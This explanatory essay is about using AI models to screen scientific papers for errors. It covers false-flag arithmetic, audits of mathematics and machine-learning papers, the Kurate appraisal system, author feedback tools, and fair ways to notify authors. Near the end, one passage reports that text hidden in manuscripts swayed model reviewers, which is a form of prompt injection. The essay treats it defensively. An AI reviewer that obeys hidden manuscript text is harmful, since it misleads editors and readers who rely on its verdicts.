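A system that answers medical questions can appraise a trial when a user asks about it, or appraise thousands of papers in advance and store the results. Screening in advance costs little, but if few papers have a fatal flaw, even a good model can raise more false flags than correct ones. Two audits, covering mathematics and machine-learning papers, report a human check of their flags, and most of the flags were right. Kurate, another system, has graded more than 4,000 clinical papers, but nobody has yet compared its grades with experts' judgements.

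### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer uses a model to screen 10,000 papers, and 2% of them (200) have a flaw that undermines the main conclusion. The model flags 90% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800. That gives 180 correct flags and 980 false ones, so only about 16% of the flags are right. If the model wrongly flags 1% instead, there are 98 false flags, and about 65% of the flags are right.

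If a share s of the papers is flawed, the model's recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are right is

rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

With recall fixed at 90%, this gives:

| Share of papers with a fatal flaw | Flags that are right, 10% false alarms | Flags that are right, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 15% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 40% | 86% | 98% |

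When flaws are rare, finding more of them barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a model found all 200 flawed papers but still flagged 10% of the rest, 17% of its flags would be correct instead of 16%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, and current models may raise far too many. If they flagged sound papers as often as Hamroun's four models gave published articles harsh verdicts, about 2% of their flags would be correct.

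A larger share of the same model's flags are correct when more of the papers it screens are flawed. If a developer screened only journals with many known problems, where perhaps 10% of papers are fatally flawed, half the flags would be right. But a sound paper in such a journal is just as likely to be falsely flagged as one anywhere else.

### Choosing which flags to check

A developer can make the model stricter by acting only on flags above a certain confidence. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, and each flag takes an expert an hour to check:

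| Threshold | Flags to check | Flawed papers found | Hours per flawed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,160 | 180 | 6.4 |
| Strict | 218 | 120 | 1.8 |

The lenient threshold finds 60 more flawed papers and takes 942 more hours, or almost 16 hours per additional paper. That may be worth it for the trials behind a treatment guideline, but probably not for screening the literature in general.

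The model itself costs little by comparison. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper and made about 51 comments on each. At that rate, 10,000 papers would cost $3,000 and produce more than 500,000 comments. A person who spent five minutes on each comment would need about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Pooling several systems would add still more comments. For screening, it is better to ask the model for the one flaw most likely to undermine each paper's conclusion.

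The order in which flags are checked should depend on how likely each flag is to be right, how much harm the paper could do if its results are wrong, and how long the check takes. A flag with a 20% chance of being right may deserve attention before one with a 60% chance if the first concerns a trial that doctors rely on and the second concerns a paper nobody cites. Flags for impossible averages can be checked first because they take a minute to confirm.

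A second model can filter the flags before a person sees them. If the filter removed 90% of the false flags in the first example and kept 95% of the correct ones, 171 correct and 98 false flags would remain. But this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The final check needs someone who knows the field, and for a flaw like the missing comparison in the supplement trial, someone who knows statistics.

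Jayaram and colleagues warn that reviewers who use AI may check the AI's review instead of the paper, and may defend its mistakes to protect their own authority. They suggest letting authors flag a point in the review as invented so that someone looks at it again.

Checking only the flagged papers doesn't show which flawed papers the model missed. In the first example, 20 of the 8,840 unflagged papers are flawed, so an expert would have to read about 2,200 of them to expect to find five flawed ones. It takes less work to plant errors in copies of papers, mix the copies into the batch, and count how many the model flags.

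### An audit of machine-learning papers

In *To Err Is Human*, GPT-5 checked 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The researchers told it to ignore questions of judgement, including the choice of experimental design. A second GPT-5 call then rechecked each flagged mistake and removed apparent false positives. An average of 4.66 flags per paper remained, and 99.2% of papers had at least one.

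Members of the research team checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This precision is far higher than the 16% in the first example, largely because small mistakes are common and fatal flaws are rare. A reference to the wrong equation counted as a mistake, as did an invalid proof. The team drew the sample from papers with at least one potentially serious flag, so the precision in other papers may differ.

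The team judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. GPT-5 had labelled 62 of those 86 as substantive, along with 14 that the team considered minor. Anyone who used its labels to decide what to check first would have left more than a quarter of the substantive mistakes until last.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This is a rough estimate, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

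Some false flags came from errors in reading the file rather than in reasoning about it. In one paper, the software that converted the page to text dropped a square root, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another, the checker objected to the symbol Z because it usually means something else, although the authors had defined it. The checker also suggested corrections, and the team accepted 157 of the 207 it examined. If an author had adopted them all without checking, about a quarter of the changes would have been bad.

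The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The increase remained when the researchers checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain it. A rising rate of false flags might explain some of it, because the 83.2% precision is a single figure for all years.

### Mathematical errors can be proved

One paper in the GPT-5 audit included a theorem that its method always gives different graphs (networks of points) different representations. GPT-5 found a gap in the proof, and a member of the research team then built a counterexample. One graph has two unconnected points with the values 0 and 2, and the other has two with the values 1 and 3. The method may swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and it then pools the old and new values. Both graphs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3, so they get the same representation and the theorem is false. Readers can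 check this in a minute without trusting the model or the researcher.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) says the main advantage of the approach is that checking a counterexample takes minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five and Castillo-Ramirez personally confirmed them all. One was in a 2023 paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, where a co-author had already noticed the same error in a proof, although the theorem still seems to hold. Confirming five out of five flagged mistakes is encouraging but weak evidence, since it is statistically compatible with a true precision of only about 50%. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

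*AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, describes a larger search in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from each of 793 arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples.

| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
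| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger doesn't specify whether people or a model verified each counterexample and classified its severity. Verifying that a counterexample works is fairly mechanical, but deciding whether it is an edge case or a major error requires judgement, so the figure in each row is less certain than the total.

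The last figure represents only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so major errors probably became rarer, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

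Under either explanation, the later figures make the papers look better than they are. Suppose a set of papers has 100 errors and a model can find 60 of them. If the authors use that model and fix all 60, an audit with the same model will find almost nothing, although 40 errors remain. An auditor should therefore use a different model from the one authors are likely to use, or have people check a sample.

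Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, screened far more papers but gives much less reason to trust the flags. The system compared the proofs in tens of thousands of arXiv papers with proofs of its own. It flagged errors in 3.6% of papers in geometric topology and 11.4% in dynamical systems. Rivin reports no systematic human check of these flags, so the percentages can't be treated as error rates. The system also flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases it marked its own proof as wrong too. The size of the audit is also unclear, because Rivin puts it at over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table of error rates adds up to about 49,000.

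Some mathematical flags are hard to check. If a model claims that a step in a proof doesn't follow but gives no counterexample, an expert has to work through the argument. In trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool, false claims that a proof was wrong were among the three problems authors reported most often.

### A weak trial design has to be judged

Reviewers have to use judgement to decide whether a trial's comparison group was unsuitable or too many people dropped out, because no counterexample can prove either problem. They must weigh how much the problem could have changed the result, and trained reviewers often disagree about this, as the RoB 2 studies showed. Trials also contain some provable errors, such as the impossible mean in the supplement trial, and a screening system should keep these separate from matters of judgement.

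Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that appraises papers in four stages. Fixed rules first collect the paper and any related documents, such as its registry entry, protocol and retraction notices. Language models then extract facts from the text, and must either link each fact to a passage or mark it as unavailable. The system next scores the paper on eight dimensions:

- statistical power, or whether the study was large enough to detect the effect
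- causal identification, or whether the design can support a causal conclusion
- preregistration
- selective reporting
- validity of the measurements
- whether the researchers specified the analysis in advance
- transparency of reporting
- conflicts of interest and funding

Finally, the model decides whether the paper should count as evidence. Some problems, such as compromised randomisation or an unsupported main claim, can exclude a paper whatever its grade.

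Kurate could probably catch the supplement researchers' switch from week 12 to week 6, because it compares papers with their registry entries. It would not catch the impossible mean, since it doesn't run the GRIM check.

Vowels and Cummins applied Kurate to 4,347 papers, of which 3,913 reported randomised trials. It graded 28% of the papers A or B. It marked 225 for inclusion as evidence, flagged 1,835 for caveats or manual checking, and excluded 2,287 (52.6%), including 72 of the 280 papers graded A. The most common reasons for exclusion were selective reporting and problems with registration, which can rule out a paper that scores well on everything else.

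So far, only the extracted facts have been compared with experts' labels. On 60 documents that Vowels and Cummins had kept out of development, the facts matched the labels in 221 of 242 cases for trial protocols (91%) and 294 of 370 for published results (79%). They acknowledge that Kurate's scores, grades and decisions have not been tested this way, because no comparable set of expert judgements exists. A correct quotation can still lead to a wrong verdict, as it often did with RoB 2.

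The share of papers that were unfit to use as evidence limits how many exclusions could be right. If 20% were unfit, at most 38% of the exclusions could be correct (20 / 52.6), even if Kurate caught every bad paper. If 50% were unfit, the limit would be 95%. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without expert appraisals of a sample.

Some of the low scores may reflect missing information rather than bad methods. Kurate found problems with statistical power in 64.4% of papers, more than on any other dimension. But in the test against experts, it correctly extracted the justification for the sample size from only 17 of 30 published results. A trial without an available protocol might therefore lose points because Kurate missed the sentence justifying its sample size.

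Older papers also tended to get lower grades. Kurate gave an A, B or C to 71.0% of papers from 2020 to 2026 but only 4.3% of those from before 2000. Vowels and Cummins note that this may partly be because registrations and protocols have become more widely available. A search system that used these grades directly could discard good older trials because they lack documents that few researchers published at the time.

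To test Kurate's verdicts, a developer could give experts 200 excluded and 200 retained papers without revealing which are which. At least two experts should appraise each paper independently, and the developer should record any disagreement rather than force a single right answer.

An auditor can also rerun the analysis in studies based on code. The Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an American company's audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Of these, 92 had at least five claims that AI agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for only 34 papers, and at least 80% for eight.

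A failed rerun doesn't prove that the result is wrong, since some papers lacked files or relied on software that no longer worked, and four depended on models that their providers had withdrawn. But some failures exposed contradictions. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%.

### Checking papers before they appear

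A false flag does much less damage if only the author sees it. Google took this approach with its Paper Assistant Tool, which lets researchers check their own conference submissions (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). The pilots were separate from peer review, and authors could ignore the comments.

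On 14 October 2026 Google released a successor, Deep Review, to the public. Buntz (2026) reports in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* that the pilots had provided feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts at four computer science conferences. A review takes about 10 to 20 minutes and separates major issues from minor ones. The tool attaches each comment to the relevant passage, so an author can see at once whether the tool has misread it.

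The evidence from the pilots comes mainly from the authors themselves. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and at ICML:

| Authors who answered that | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| They would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

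The two conferences in the pilots had over 4,700 submissions, so most authors probably didn't answer, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to. Nobody independently checked the errors they reported. Still, the first two rows show that many authors wanted to use the tool again even though they found a good deal of its feedback unreliable. A mistaken comment took them only a few minutes to discard and did no other harm, but it could have harmed them if it had been published under their names.

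### Authors who write for the checker

Once authors know that a model will grade their papers, they have a reason to write for the model. This may improve the research. An author who knows that Kurate rewards preregistration may register the next trial properly. But an author can also improve only the description. Adding a vague sentence about a sample-size calculation, for example, raises the score if the checker accepts it, even though the trial is no better.

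Tools that help honest authors may also make bad papers harder to recognise. Jayaram and colleagues point out that fixing the obvious problems can make a weak paper look stronger, so human reviewers have to work harder to tell it from a good one. The computer scientist Nika Haghtalab, a programme chair of NeurIPS, told Buntz that AI already makes it easier to produce papers that look polished but are weak in substance.

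A partial remedy is to check papers against evidence that the author can't easily rewrite. A dated registry entry shows which outcome the researchers planned to measure, whatever the paper says. The original data and code can show whether the reported analysis was the one they ran. A developer can also have people appraise a random sample of high-scoring papers, and revise the checker when they find bad papers.

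*Invisible Text Injection* found that text deliberately hidden in manuscripts had swayed model reviewers. Screening software should therefore give the model only the text a human reader can see, and a model's verdict alone should not be enough for a paper to pass.

### Telling authors about a flag

Each of the 980 false flags in the first example would affect a group of researchers whose paper has no fatal flaw. If a website published all the flags, colleagues and employers might take them for findings of misconduct, and a later correction would reach fewer people. Although Rivin's list of Euler's supposed errors won't hurt Euler, a similar list could make it harder for a doctoral student to find a job.

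News reports can make this worse by reporting flags as errors. According to the headline of the report by 程, 99.2% of papers in top venues have problems. That figure is the share of papers with at least one flag in the GPT-5 audit, and most of the flags that people checked were false or minor.

The fairest first step is usually a private message from a person who has checked the flag. It should quote the passage, explain the problem and allow for an innocent explanation. For the supplement trial, it might read:

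> Your abstract reports a mean of 3.47 for 20 people on a test marked in whole points. No total of whole points divided by 20 gives 3.47. Did you analyse fewer than 20 people, or is this a typing error? I checked the calculation by hand and have included it below.

The authors can answer this in a few minutes, and it doesn't accuse them of anything. A message about the missing comparison should likewise ask whether they compared the groups and, if so, what they found.

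Authors and journals can ignore private messages for years while doctors keep relying on the paper. Whoever sends the flag should therefore set a deadline for a reply, and go straight to the journal if patients could be at risk. Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record linked to each paper, showing which mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. This would be fairer than a bare list of flags if it also showed the authors' reply and marked flags that turned out to be wrong. The record should include only flags that a person has checked, to protect authors from the 980 false ones.

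Vowels and Cummins worry about harm to science as a whole as well as to individual authors. They don't want their results used to argue for cutting research funding or weakening scientific institutions, and Vowels sees them as a reason to invest more in methodological support and replication. Researchers who publish a screening study can make such misuse harder by reporting how many flags people checked and how many they confirmed, though headlines may still cite only the total number of flags.
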